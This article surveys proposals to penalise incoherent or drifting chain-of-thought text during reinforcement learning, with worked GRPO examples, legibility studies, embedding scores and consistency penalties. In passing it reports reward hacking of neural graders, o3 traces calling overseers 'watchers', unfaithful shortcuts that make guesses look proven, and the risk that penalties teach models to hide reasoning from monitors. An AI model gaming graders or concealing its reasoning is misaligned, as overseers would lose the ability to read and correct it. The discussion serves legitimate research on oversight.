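# Measuring the semantic coherence of a model's reasoning and using it as a training penalty

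## Why reasoning text drifts and what a coherence penalty would do

A coherence penalty is a deduction from a language model's training reward that grows as the model's written reasoning becomes less coherent or strays from the ordinary meaning of its words. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train these models mostly on whether the final answer is right, which leaves the trace free to change. Some traces mix languages, repeat odd words or give familiar terms meanings that differ from ordinary usage. Language drift usually refers to this shift during training, in a model's wording or in what its words mean, away from ordinary human usage.

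### From worked solutions to outcome reward

A problem from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, illustrates how the training works. John takes his new dog to a groomer who charges $100 and gives new customers 30% off. What does the grooming cost? The discount is $30, so the answer is $70.

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a worked solution, often one a person wrote. Developers adjust the model's parameters so that each token (a word or piece of a word) in the solution becomes more probable given the tokens before it. If the solution reads "he gets a $30 discount, so the cost is $70", the model learns that phrasing along with the number.

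Training with outcome reward does not require worked solutions. The model writes its own trace and answer, a program checks the answer against the known result, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that R1-Zero, a model trained this way without a prior supervised stage, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The only other reward was for format, mainly for placing the reasoning between designated tags.

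The method behind R1-Zero is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each output against other outputs for the same question. The model samples a group of outputs, 16 per question in R1-Zero's case, and the checker gives each one a reward *r*. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The advantage measures how much better or worse an output scored than its group's average, and it sets the direction and size of the update. Suppose the model samples four answers to the grooming question and gets 70, 70, 30 and 130. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the two right outputs more probable and the two wrong ones less probable, with a cap on how much one step can gain from changing these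 probabilities. The same advantage applies to the whole output, so if a trace contains a sound calculation next to a clumsy phrase and ends in the right answer, the update makes both the calculation and the phrase more probable.

A developer who wants to train for something besides right answers can add a term to the reward or to the loss. A reward term changes the score of each sampled output, which GRPO then compares with the scores of the rest of the group. The loss is the quantity that the optimiser lowers when it changes the parameters, so a loss term affects the parameters directly, without this comparison.

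The standard example is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is the sum over all possible texts *t* of *P*(*t*) × log(*P*(*t*)/*Q*(*t*)), and it equals zero when the two are the same. Developers use the penalty to keep the model in training close to a fixed reference model, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. GRPO puts this penalty in the loss, while the older method of proximal policy optimization (PPO) subtracts it from the reward at every token. DeepSeek-AI point out that PPO's deductions add up over a long response, so the penalty may limit length as well as divergence. Where the penalty is applied can therefore change what the model learns.

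### What outcome reward leaves unconstrained

The grooming problem comes from *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), which compares copies of a small Llama model, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and one with outcome reward. Both gave 70 as the answer. The supervised copy computed the discount and subtracted it. The copy trained on outcome reward labeled the $100 "the cost of the dog", took 30% off "the cost of the dog", and then labeled the result as the cost of the grooming, although the problem doesn't include the dog's price. In both cases the arithmetic is right, the checker accepts the answer, and the reward is 1.

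Training still puts some indirect pressure on wording. The model has to use its own trace to reach the answer, so phrasing that confuses the model will tend to lower its reward. A personal blog post, *Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers*, describes the result as good "self-reasoning", meaning that the trace needs to persuade only the model that wrote it, since no other reader affects the reward. The KL penalty also discourages departures from the reference model's way of writing. Its coefficient was only 0.001 in R1-Zero's training, though. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the penalty could do little about slow drift.

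Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome reward permits unlimited drift where supervised fine-tuning does not, but this doesn't mean that outcome reward must cause drift. In their experiments, two of three small models wrote traces that were harder for other language models to follow after outcome reward than after supervised fine-tuning. The third, a Qwen model that could already solve many of the problems before training, showed almost no difference. They explain drift as a by-product of a model having to find new behaviour to earn the reward. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence comes from only one dataset and three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

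The best-known case in a large model is R1-Zero, which sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one trace. DeepSeek-AI attributes the mixing to the base model's multilingual training data. It is debatable whether this counts as drift, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, as Sullivan and Koller note. DeepSeek-AI responded by adding a reward for keeping to one language, which is closely related to the coherence penalty.

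OpenAI's o3 model repeatedly uses words such as "vantage", "marinade" and "watchers" in odd ways in its reasoning traces. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) quotes a passage that OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research recorded, in which o3 writes that "we may produce disclaim disclaim vantage". Some of this vocabulary can be understood, such as "watchers", which refers to human overseers in other traces, but no one has found a meaning for much of the rest.

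Researchers disagree about how common such text is. Jose tested 14 models on graduate-level science questions and found that every reasoning model outside Anthropic's Claude family sometimes wrote illegible traces before answering in readable prose. But when *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* ran the same code on DeepSeek's R1 through a different hosting provider, the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original run. Such a large difference between two runs of the same code is a reason to be careful about quoting any rate.

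Researchers can induce this drift in small experiments. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026), researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with GRPO, using a high sampling temperature (more randomness in the choice of each token) and a bonus for unpredictable text. In several runs, accuracy held steady or rose while the traces filled with stray code fragments and scraps of other languages, though the steps that solved the problem stayed readable. The researchers judged that the model's accuracy did not depend on the gibberish. They usually saw little of it with ordinary settings, and they call their set-up unrealistic. Still, the runs show that a trace can contain a lot of nonsense and receive full reward.

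### The penalised objective

The proposed remedy fits on one line:

total reward = correctness − λ × semantic cost

Semantic cost is the number that some measure assigns to a trace for being incoherent or drifting in meaning, and higher is worse. The weight λ sets how much a unit of it matters next to a right answer. The coherence penalty is the semantic cost as it enters training, with its weight and its form, and the grader is whatever computes the number. In the grooming example, with costs invented for illustration and λ = 0.5, the group of four outputs looks like this:

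| Sampled output | Correctness | Semantic cost | Total reward | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trace, answer 70 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | +1.00 | +1.21 |
| "Cost of the dog" trace, answer 70 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.70 | +1.00 | +0.73 |
| Clear trace, answer 30 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −1.00 | −0.73 |
| Confused trace, answer 130 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.30 | −1.00 | −1.21 |

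Training now reinforces the clear, correct trace most strongly. The "cost of the dog" trace still has a positive advantage, so training still makes it more probable, but less strongly than before.

Three parts of that line need work, and the problem with the weight, λ, is the easiest to see from the table. Raising λ to 2 brings the advantage of the "cost of the dog" trace down to zero, but its total reward then equals that of the clear trace with the wrong answer. At any higher weight, the clear but wrong trace earns more than the clumsy but correct one. When all four answers in a group are correct, correctness drops out of the comparison. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the semantic cost alone then determines the advantages, however small λ is.

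Defining incoherence is harder, because the term covers largely unrelated faults. Another trace that Sullivan and Koller print, about a girl with two fewer jewels than a boy who has 25, contains the equation 2 − 25 = 23. Every term in it refers to the right thing and the final answer of 23 is correct, but the equation is false. A measure of consistent word use would catch the grooming trace but pass this one, while an arithmetic checker would catch this one but pass the grooming trace.

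The grader can be a plain formula, such as the share of words in the expected language, or an embedding model, which turns each piece of text into a vector (an embedding) so that closeness of vectors approximates closeness of meaning. It can also be a second language model that tries to follow the trace or gives it a score. Any of these can be wrong, and training will reinforce traces that the grader scores too highly. DeepSeek-AI declined to use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to raise such scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure, a failure known as reward hacking. The blog post on self-reasoning raises the idea of asking a group of language models how coherent a trace is, but says this would probably be of limited use because the graders would not improve along with the reasoning they grade.

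### A name without a standard measure

Researchers have no agreed formula for a semantic coherence penalty, as they do for accuracy or KL divergence, and few have trained a model on anything they call semantic coherence. Most of the evidence on what such a penalty would do comes from related training signals: rewards for keeping to one language, penalties on repetition or on divergence from a reference model, and rewards from a judge.

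The words "drift" and "coherence" are little help in finding them. *ProSR* (2026), on models that reason about images, adds several weighted terms to its accuracy reward, including one called "drift". This term splits the trace into early, middle and late segments, averages the model's uncertainty about its next token over each, and reduces the reward if the late average exceeds the middle one by more than a set margin. It penalises hesitation near the end of a trace, so a trace could change the meaning of every noun without triggering it. *Pixelis* (2026) uses "coherence" to name a reward for orderly chains of visual tool use, which is even further from the meaning of sentences.

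Other work penalises a form of incoherence under a different name. One reward design in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a grading model to flag traces that loop, because models had been repeating early steps to collect partial credit for them. A flagged trace loses 0.3 from its reward only if it fails to reach the exact answer, so the penalty discourages looping only in traces that fail.

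### Why anyone would want the penalty

People want readable or coherent traces for different reasons, and the reasons call for different penalties.

DeepSeek-AI made R1's reasoning easier to read in order to improve the product. Before the reinforcement learning that produced R1, the successor to R1-Zero, they fine-tuned the model on traces that human annotators and another language model had rewritten in a conversational first person. They say that users find such reasoning more intuitive and that mixed languages disrupt comprehension. Their concern is legibility, which is how well a particular reader, human or model, can follow the trace. A penalty on language mixing, broken grammar or unexplained jargon would help with this. DeepSeek-AI also warn that the friendly manner may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid style mostly reflects their own engineering.

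Researchers who monitor traces for signs of bad intent need text that is legible and also faithful, which means that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A penalty that rewards pleasant prose can make traces more legible but less faithful. Jose, who wants legible traces for this kind of monitoring, worries that training for them might make the text look good in other ways without a matching change in what the model is doing. An overseer would probably be better off with an ugly trace that reveals a bad plan than with a fluent one that hides it. A penalty meant to help oversight therefore has to depend only on whether a reader can understand the text, not on whether the content is welcome.

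Another hope is that coherent reasoning leads to better answers. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies this idea to small reasoning models. It scores each step of a trace, so that invented steps are not rewarded just because the final answer is right, and it penalises sentences that closely resemble earlier ones. This method targets the soundness of the steps, which may have little to do with readable wording. When Jose drew 100 samples per question from the model QwQ, the correlation between the legibility of a trace and the correctness of its answer averaged close to zero (0.061). If that holds more widely, making traces more readable will not by itself raise accuracy.

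The remaining motive is to save computing time, since every token uses some. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) spreads a length penalty over the steps of a trace according to how much each step raises the probability of the right answer, so that the penalty falls on padding rather than progress. Cruder penalties can remove the reasoning too. In the *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* experiments, a model trained to hit a budget of 50 tokens was given a problem about two runners in a 200-metre race, one of whom takes 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds. The model wrote that the speeds "are known", gave the result as 14 metres instead of the correct 56, and repeated it twice to fill the space. The trace contains no reasoning, even though it is short and grammatical and stays on one subject in one language.

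## Choosing which fault to penalise

A developer who wants to penalise incoherence can choose from at least six faults. The table illustrates each with an invented trace for the grooming problem, in which John pays $70 after a 30% discount on $100.

| Fault | Example | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or mixed-language tokens | "The discount sidebar is 三十 dollars. Vantage so John pays $70." | The expected language, and how likely each word is in its context |
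| A word whose meaning shifts | "The discount is $30. Take it from $100 and the discount is $70." | What the word refers to each time it occurs |
| A step that does not follow | "John is a new customer. Therefore he pays $70." | Enough of the subject to judge whether the earlier lines support this one |
| A change of topic | "The discount is $30. Poodles need grooming every six weeks." | What the question asks, and what would help to answer it |
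| Repetition without progress | "The discount is $30. So the discount comes to $30." | What the trace has already established |
| An answer that contradicts the trace | "The discount is $40, so John pays $60. Answer: $70." | The conclusion the trace settles on, and the submitted answer |

Some nonsense tokens are easy to catch. A program that checks which script each character belongs to would find the Chinese in the first example, but it would miss "vantage", an English word in the wrong place. Sullivan and Koller quote reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, found during an evaluation by the testing organisation METR. It includes the lines "Ear illusions" and "But forging above", in which every word is in the dictionary. To flag text like this, a grader needs to estimate how probable the words are in context, which usually means using a language model. But unusual text can also make sense. Sullivan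 and Koller give an example in the clipped style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Many programmers could probably understand it without help.

A word or symbol can change meaning partway through a trace while every sentence still looks normal. In one example from *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, the model was supposed to put its answer after the marker "####". It correctly added up five activities to get 8 hours, then converted the 8 into "four '8's" and output "####" as the answer. It had started using the marker as a code for the number instead of a label for where the answer goes. A grader that saw the trace but not the prompt would have trouble noticing this.

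Detecting a step that does not follow takes the most knowledge. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", in which a model uses a subtly invalid step to make a guess at a hard maths problem look proven. The prose is fluent and on topic, so the grader has to be able to do the maths to catch the error. Missing steps are even harder to detect, because what counts as a gap depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a trace can be locally coherent and still skip reasoning that only a strong model could fill in. Anyone designing a penalty on gaps therefore has to specify whom the trace is for.

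The remaining faults are easy to detect in crude cases but otherwise hard to separate from good reasoning. One model in the *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects* experiments, trained to use about 500 tokens, solved a short counting question and then invented a "Problem 2" from the prompt's instructions about length. Another solved a problem about marbles and then printed the boxed answer, 26, repeatedly. A simple string comparison would catch the repeated answer. But penalising every restatement will also penalise a model for checking its work, and penalising every digression will discourage it from recalling a similar problem. Contradictions are hard to judge for the same reason. If a model reaches $130 and then changes the figure to $70 because a discount should lower the price, its trace contains two conflicting conclusions, and the grader has to recognise that the model has dropped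 the first.

In general, the easier a fault is to detect, the less we learn about the reasoning from its absence. Filtering for stray characters from other writing systems takes very little compute, but any argument written in English would pass, even if its reasoning were wrong. Reliably checking every inference is almost as much work as solving the problem again.

### Consistency across conversations

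All of these faults occur within a single response, but a model can avoid them all and still contradict itself between conversations. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models, in separate prompts, whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. A grader that reads one trace at a time cannot detect this contradiction, because doing so requires comparing the two responses.

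Unlike the readability or meaningfulness of reasoning, belief consistency can be tested exactly. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes three training penalties based on representation theorems from decision theory. By these theorems, a set of answers or choices obeys certain axioms if and only if it could be explained by some well-defined objective, such as a probability distribution or a utility function.

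The simplest of the penalties applies to probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and, in another query, a 60% chance that it won't. By its own figures, 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays 50 cents if it stays dry. Someone who sells the model both tickets collects 60 cents and pays out 50 whatever the weather. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a guaranteed profit of this kind exists exactly when no probability distribution fits the stated numbers. Andrews uses the size of the profit as the penalty:

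penalty = max over stakes *b* of [ min over outcomes ω of Σ *bᵢ* × (*Iᵢ*(ω) − *pᵢ*) ], with Σ |*bᵢ*| ≤ 1

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to event *i*, *Iᵢ*(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it doesn't, and *bᵢ* is the stake on the event, which is negative when the bettor sells. In the rain example, stakes of −0.5 on each event guarantee the bettor a profit of 0.1. No other stakes guarantee more, so the penalty is 0.1. If the model lowered its second probability to 40%, the penalty would be zero.

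Another penalty applies to spending. Suppose a model buys basket A for $10 when basket B would have cost $9, and later, at different prices, buys B for $10 when A would have cost $9. No stable set of preferences in which more is better can explain both purchases. The penalty is the fraction by which the budgets must shrink before the conflict disappears, which is 10% here. Andrews also adapts a result on financial choices under uncertainty to test whether a model's portfolios fit one set of beliefs and one utility function. A program can compute all three penalties from the model's answers without human labels, and each is zero exactly when the axioms hold.

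Andrews proposes these penalties but reports no training runs. There may be little to correct in simple cases. He cites tests in which GPT-3.5's spending choices averaged above 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, though the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets. He also stresses that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and goals, so the penalties could only supplement other training signals.

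### Why prose has no equivalent test

Andrews's penalties work because whoever writes the questions already knows how they are related. "Rain" and "no rain" exclude each other and cover every case, so a program can check the numbers without any information about weather. In a reasoning trace, the model writes freely, so someone has to work out which claims the text makes and how they are related before any rule can apply. Whether "the cost of the dog" contradicts the grooming problem depends on what the interpreter takes the phrase to refer to. The interpreter can be wrong, so a semantic penalty of zero would mean only that the interpreter had found no fault.

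Even in Andrews's setting, a model may answer the same choice problem differently when its wording changes. He therefore generates the formal problem first, writes several descriptions of it, and counts any disagreement between the answers as a violation. A reasoning trace, however, has no formal original to compare it with.

Semantic coherence also has no agreed axioms to test. Probabilities of 60% for rain and 60% for no rain are inconsistent in any context, but few rules about prose are this strict. A good proof by contradiction, for example, assumes a statement to refute it, so it contains both the statement and its denial. Metaphor and shorthand depart from literal meaning without confusing the people who use them. No theorem establishes that a passage makes sense if and only if it has certain checkable properties.

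Parts of a trace are exceptions, such as arithmetic and proofs written in a formal language, which a program can verify.

### Testing whether the strange text is load-bearing

Before penalising a fault, a developer should check whether the model relies on the text that contains it, by removing the text and seeing whether the model's accuracy falls. If a strange phrase is filler, a penalty can remove it with little effect on accuracy, but otherwise the penalty may remove something the model needs.

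Jose tried a version of this on 14 models, ten of them reasoning models. His questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 problems, with the multiple-choice options removed. GPT-4o scored the traces for illegibility. In Jose's examples, text that scores 3 is condensed but readable, and text that scores above 5 is difficult to follow. Later parts of a trace were much more likely to be illegible than the beginning, and harder questions produced more illegible text even after he adjusted for length.

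For the removal test, Jose used QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. He cut each trace where a chunk scored 6 or more, closed the reasoning section and made the model answer immediately. Incorrect answers increased by 36%. He concluded that the illegible text was somewhat useful to the model.

The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because cutting the trace removes more than the gibberish. Suppose a trace reads "17 + 25 is 42, vantage vantage, 42 + 30 is 72". A cut at the first "vantage" also removes the second sum, so accuracy could fall even if "vantage" did nothing. Jose's chunks were about 5,000 characters long, so some readable text could be removed with the unreadable text around it. He got similar results with 500-character chunks, which makes chunk size an unlikely explanation, but the cut still removes any readable reasoning that comes after it. The model also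 has to answer from a trace that stops abruptly, which is probably unlike its training.

Deleting only the meaningless words would be a better test. Jose argues that this is hard to do because useful words appear among the nonsense. One trace includes the phrase "three product calculation" among unrelated words, and the answer to the question was three. When he asked a Claude model to explain the passage, it replied only that it was confused.

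In his repeated samples, legibility and correctness had almost no correlation on average, which suggests that illegible text has no special advantage, although the correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others. A model may therefore get some use out of illegible text in one trace and do just as well with plain reasoning in another.

Some gibberish comes from the way a provider runs the model, which a training penalty can't fix. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, changing the provider made R1 more accurate as well as more legible. On the questions where the original traces were least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new provider's. Jose replied that bad hosting had contaminated his R1 results. He thinks the results from Qwen models depend less on the provider, but he isn't confident. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes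 further trouble reproducing the behaviour in open models. It also describes the limits of using language models as judges. Their scores can differ, and they may mark down Chinese words that make sense in context.

### Gibberish that appears to do nothing

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, from a research programme called SPAR, suggests the opposite. The researchers started with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters distilled from R1, meaning that they had learned to imitate its outputs. During training, they varied the sampling temperature from 0.9 to 1.5, the KL coefficient from −0.1 to 0.1, and the target number of tokens. Grok 4 Fast, a language model from xAI, rated readability from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better, the reverse of Jose's scale. The rating combined use of English, grammar, word choice, ease of understanding and length,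 so two traces with quite different faults could receive the same score.

Raising the temperature was the most effective way to produce gibberish. On Big-Math, a larger collection that includes harder problems, a temperature of 1.5 produced it without the bonus for unpredictable text used on GSM8K. The strange tokens persisted when the researchers sampled the trained model at a temperature of 1. In a problem about how many walnut trees a park will have after workers add 6 to the existing 4, the trace has a Chinese phrase meaning "is the best" where a connecting phrase such as "now I" would normally go, but the numbers are intact and the answer of 10 is right. Some odd tokens, such as "Illuminate", appeared in several runs with different random seeds.

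A negative KL coefficient reverses the usual penalty and rewards the model for departing from its reference model. Models trained this way often solved the problem in plain language and then added junk, in one case the characters "!$" hundreds of times. The junk increased the divergence without disturbing the calculation. When the researchers asked a model why it had repeated its boxed answer, it mostly restated the solution. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, models often stayed legible to the end of training despite the same kind of reward, probably because they rarely sampled junk that training could reinforce.

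Token budgets did not produce a useful private shorthand either. As the researchers gradually reduced the budget in one run, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The text was still mostly legible, but the model seemed to do too little reasoning for the harder problems.

The SPAR researchers judged whether gibberish was useful mainly by reading the traces, which is weaker evidence than an intervention. In a footnote, they describe a stricter test, which would fine-tune one copy of the base model on the original traces and another on the same traces with the gibberish deleted. If the copies were equally accurate, the gibberish probably contributed nothing. This test would also avoid the abrupt stop in Jose's test, because the second copy would learn to write traces without gibberish. Neither Jose nor the SPAR researchers ran this experiment.

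### How both results can hold

Task difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. QwQ answered graduate-level science questions, while many of the SPAR examples are short arithmetic problems that need few written steps.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested the effect of difficulty directly. They took traces that led to right answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The alteration might change a number or confidently assert a wrong answer. If the model then answered wrongly, the altered step had probably influenced the answer. Google's Gemma-2-9B answered wrongly in 3.9% of trials on GSM8K and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The type of alteration differed between the two, so Jia and Mu also compared number changes alone. These led to errors in 64.5% of trials on multistep arithmetic, about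 16 times the GSM8K rate. A Llama model showed a similar pattern.

The 40.9% figure is probably too high. In a random sample of the BIG-Bench Hard trials, human annotators put the error rate at 24%, while the automatic labels gave 44%. But the annotators found no such errors in the GSM8K sample, so the difference between easy and hard tasks remains.

Jia and Mu also tested the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation that SPAR had used as a starting model. Altered steps led to errors in only 5.1% of trials on GSM8K and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. This fits the SPAR finding that such models can work around bad text. However, Jia and Mu altered steps that came after the model's main reasoning section, so the model may already have worked out the answer. When a model ignores an altered step, the false statement stays in the trace and contradicts the correct answer.

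These experiments suggest that models depend more on their written text when a task is near the limit of their ability, which makes removing any of that text riskier. They don't establish that models rely on gibberish to solve hard problems, because a false but meaningful step is different from gibberish.

The origin of the gibberish may also matter. SPAR produced it with random sampling or direct rewards for divergence, in fairly short training runs. Jose favours a different explanation for the text he saw, which he calls vestigial reasoning. On this account, outcome reward reinforces whole traces, so odd words that happened to come before a useful step may survive and help to trigger that step, even though they carry no content. A commenter on *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* expects models to start using gibberish in longer training simply because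 it is already there. Nobody has tested this in the SPAR set-up.

### What the test implies for a penalty

If gibberish doesn't help the model reach its answer, penalising it should reduce accuracy only a little, since the model can drop it and keep the calculation. A developer who only wants clean traces to show users could filter the gibberish out of the finished traces and leave the training objective alone.

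If the model relies on the strange text to reach its answer, the effect of penalising that text is less certain. The model might express the same reasoning step in plain words, as the developer wants. It might also lose accuracy, or learn to do the step without writing it down, which would leave an overseer with less to read.

Jose found a near-zero correlation between legibility and correctness, which is somewhat encouraging. GRPO compares samples from the same question, so if legible traces are correct as often as illegible ones, a penalty can favour legible traces without favouring wrong answers. But the correlation is an average that includes questions on which illegible traces were correct more often, and on those the penalty would work against correctness. We also can't tell from a correlation measured before training how the model will respond once the penalty applies.

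A developer should therefore run the removal test on the model and tasks that the penalty will cover, including the hardest ones. Strange text that appears to be filler on GSM8K may still be needed on problems the model can only just solve.

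## Scoring a trace with embeddings and entailment tests

The cheapest way to score the meaning of a trace is to compare embeddings. A program splits the trace into sentences, numbered steps or overlapping windows of several sentences, embeds each piece and computes the cosine similarity of chosen pairs:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. The same formula applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A simple drift penalty would be 1 minus the average similarity.

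The developer also has to decide what to compare each piece with, and this choice determines which faults the score can detect.

| Comparison | What it can detect | What it tends to miss or misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Each step with the next | An abrupt change of topic, or near-repetition | A false step on the same topic, or slow drift in which every step is close to the last |
| Each step with the question | Text that wanders away from the problem | An error about the right subject, or a useful detour in different vocabulary |
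| The whole trace with a reference solution | Missing or unrelated content | A changed number, or a valid method that the reference doesn't use |

In the grooming problem, the sentence about poodles needing grooming every six weeks might score well against the question because both are about grooming a dog. A trace that multiplies $100 by 0.7 might score lower when compared with a reference that subtracts $30.

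### What cosine similarity misses

"John pays $130" shares nearly all its words with "John pays $70", so the two sentences will probably have similar embeddings although only one is true. Negation causes the same problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about Fulbright grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple example testing sensitivity to negation.

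*Sentence Smith* (2025) measures how often different edits fool embedding models. Negation fooled them in 29.17% of cases, and swapping the roles of two participants fooled them in 20.84%. Swapping two variables in an equation is a similar edit, but we can't infer from results on ordinary sentences how often it would fool the models in algebra.

The most detailed evidence comes from software that uses cosine similarity to decide whether two texts still mean the same thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed check meant to flag rewritten instructions that had drifted from the original. The check flagged a rewrite if its similarity to the original was below 0.60, and it caught none of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608.

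According to Frias, the check failed because reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully can replace almost every word. In his data, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original and full restatements about 6%, so a score that mostly tracks wording rated the reversals as closer to the original. The check was worst at detecting weakened obligations ("must" to "should") and changed quantities, which it tended to rate as closer to the original than faithful rewrites.

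Embeddings contain some of the missing information. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same amount of word overlap, the two best embedding models usually told them apart. But the best threshold depended on the amount of overlap, so no fixed threshold worked well for all cases. His test sets were small and contained instructions, where the two texts are supposed to mean the same thing. Neighbouring steps of a trace are supposed to differ, so his results apply most directly to comparing a trace with a reference solution.

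### The dual redundancy penalty

*Reconsidering Overthinking* (Zhen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) puts an embedding score directly into a training reward. The penalty is meant to stop models from repeating themselves, so it is related to a drift penalty but is not one.

They first find the earliest sentence in a response that states the correct answer. Everything after it counts as external redundancy, which they measure as a share of the response:

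ERD = 1 − (tokens up to and including that sentence / all tokens)

Internal redundancy is repetition before that point. The Internal Redundancy Degree (IRD) measures it by sliding a window over the sentences, embedding the text in each window and averaging the cosine similarity of adjacent windows. The window's size is a fixed proportion of the text. For example, if the window covers 20% of the text and moves 10% at a time, a 50-sentence solution gives nine windows of ten sentences that advance five sentences at a time. Adjacent windows then share half their sentences, which raises the similarity of any text, so an IRD of 0.7 is informative only in comparison with other texts measured the same way.

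Zhen and colleagues checked the measure on 20 problems from each of three benchmarks, comparing R1's traces with solutions by humans and GPT-4o. R1's average IRD was higher on all three benchmarks. This is consistent with R1 repeating itself more, but its traces also differ from polished solutions in length and style.

The reward is zero for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns the product of two multipliers:

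reward = [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−20 × (IRD − 0.7)))] × [1 − ERD]

The first multiplier is about 0.88 at an IRD of 0.6, 0.50 at 0.7 and 0.12 at 0.8, so the penalty is mild at moderate similarity, then rises steeply. If a 500-token response has an IRD of 0.6 and first states the correct answer at token 400, its reward is 0.88 × 0.8, or about 0.70. Multiplying also ensures that a repetitive right answer never gets a lower reward than a wrong one.

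Zhen and colleagues used GRPO to train two models distilled from R1. They trained only on maths problems whose numeric answers had at least two digits, because a single digit could easily appear by chance before the model had solved the problem. They tested the models on GSM8K, MATH500 (500 harder maths problems) and AIME24, the competition problems that DeepSeek-AI used to test R1-Zero. Each table cell gives the values before and after training.

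| Model and benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning tokens | IRD | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 84.1 → 84.9 | 1,555 → 513 | 0.737 → 0.496 | 0.430 → 0.057 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 82.2 → 83.8 | 3,549 → 1,505 | 0.775 → 0.510 | 0.552 → 0.079 |
| 1.5B, AIME24 | 28.5 → 34.0 | 8,681 → 6,077 | 0.714 → 0.725 | 0.286 → 0.109 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.1 → 90.9 | 844 → 318 | 0.700 → 0.518 | 0.360 → 0.065 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 91.2 → 89.8 | 2,836 → 1,200 | 0.781 → 0.587 | 0.516 → 0.061 |
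| 7B, AIME24 | 52.3 → 53.2 | 7,241 → 5,025 | 0.778 → 0.774 | 0.311 → 0.037 |

Average length fell by 41.3% for the smaller model and 40.1% for the larger one. Average accuracy rose by about 2.6 points for the smaller model and hardly changed for the larger. The rise can't be credited to the penalty, because the baseline is the model before any of this training, and reinforcement learning on maths problems might have raised accuracy by itself.

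On AIME24, IRD barely changed for either model. The larger model wrote about 5,000 tokens before its first correct answer originally and about 4,800 after training. This rough estimate, which multiplies average length by the average share of text before that answer, implies that most of the saving came from stopping sooner after the answer. The embedding score had little visible effect on the hardest problems, where incoherent reasoning would probably matter most.

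The two penalties also differed in their effect on accuracy. Starting from another 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhen and colleagues first applied only the penalty on text after the answer. After 160 steps, ERD had fallen to 0.09 with almost no change in accuracy. When they added the internal penalty, accuracy fell along with IRD, most of all on AIME24. The pattern was similar in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They propose that some apparent repetition connects one step to the next, and that without it the model has to make larger jumps than it can manage. This agrees with Jia and Mu's finding that altering a written step does more damage on harder tasks.

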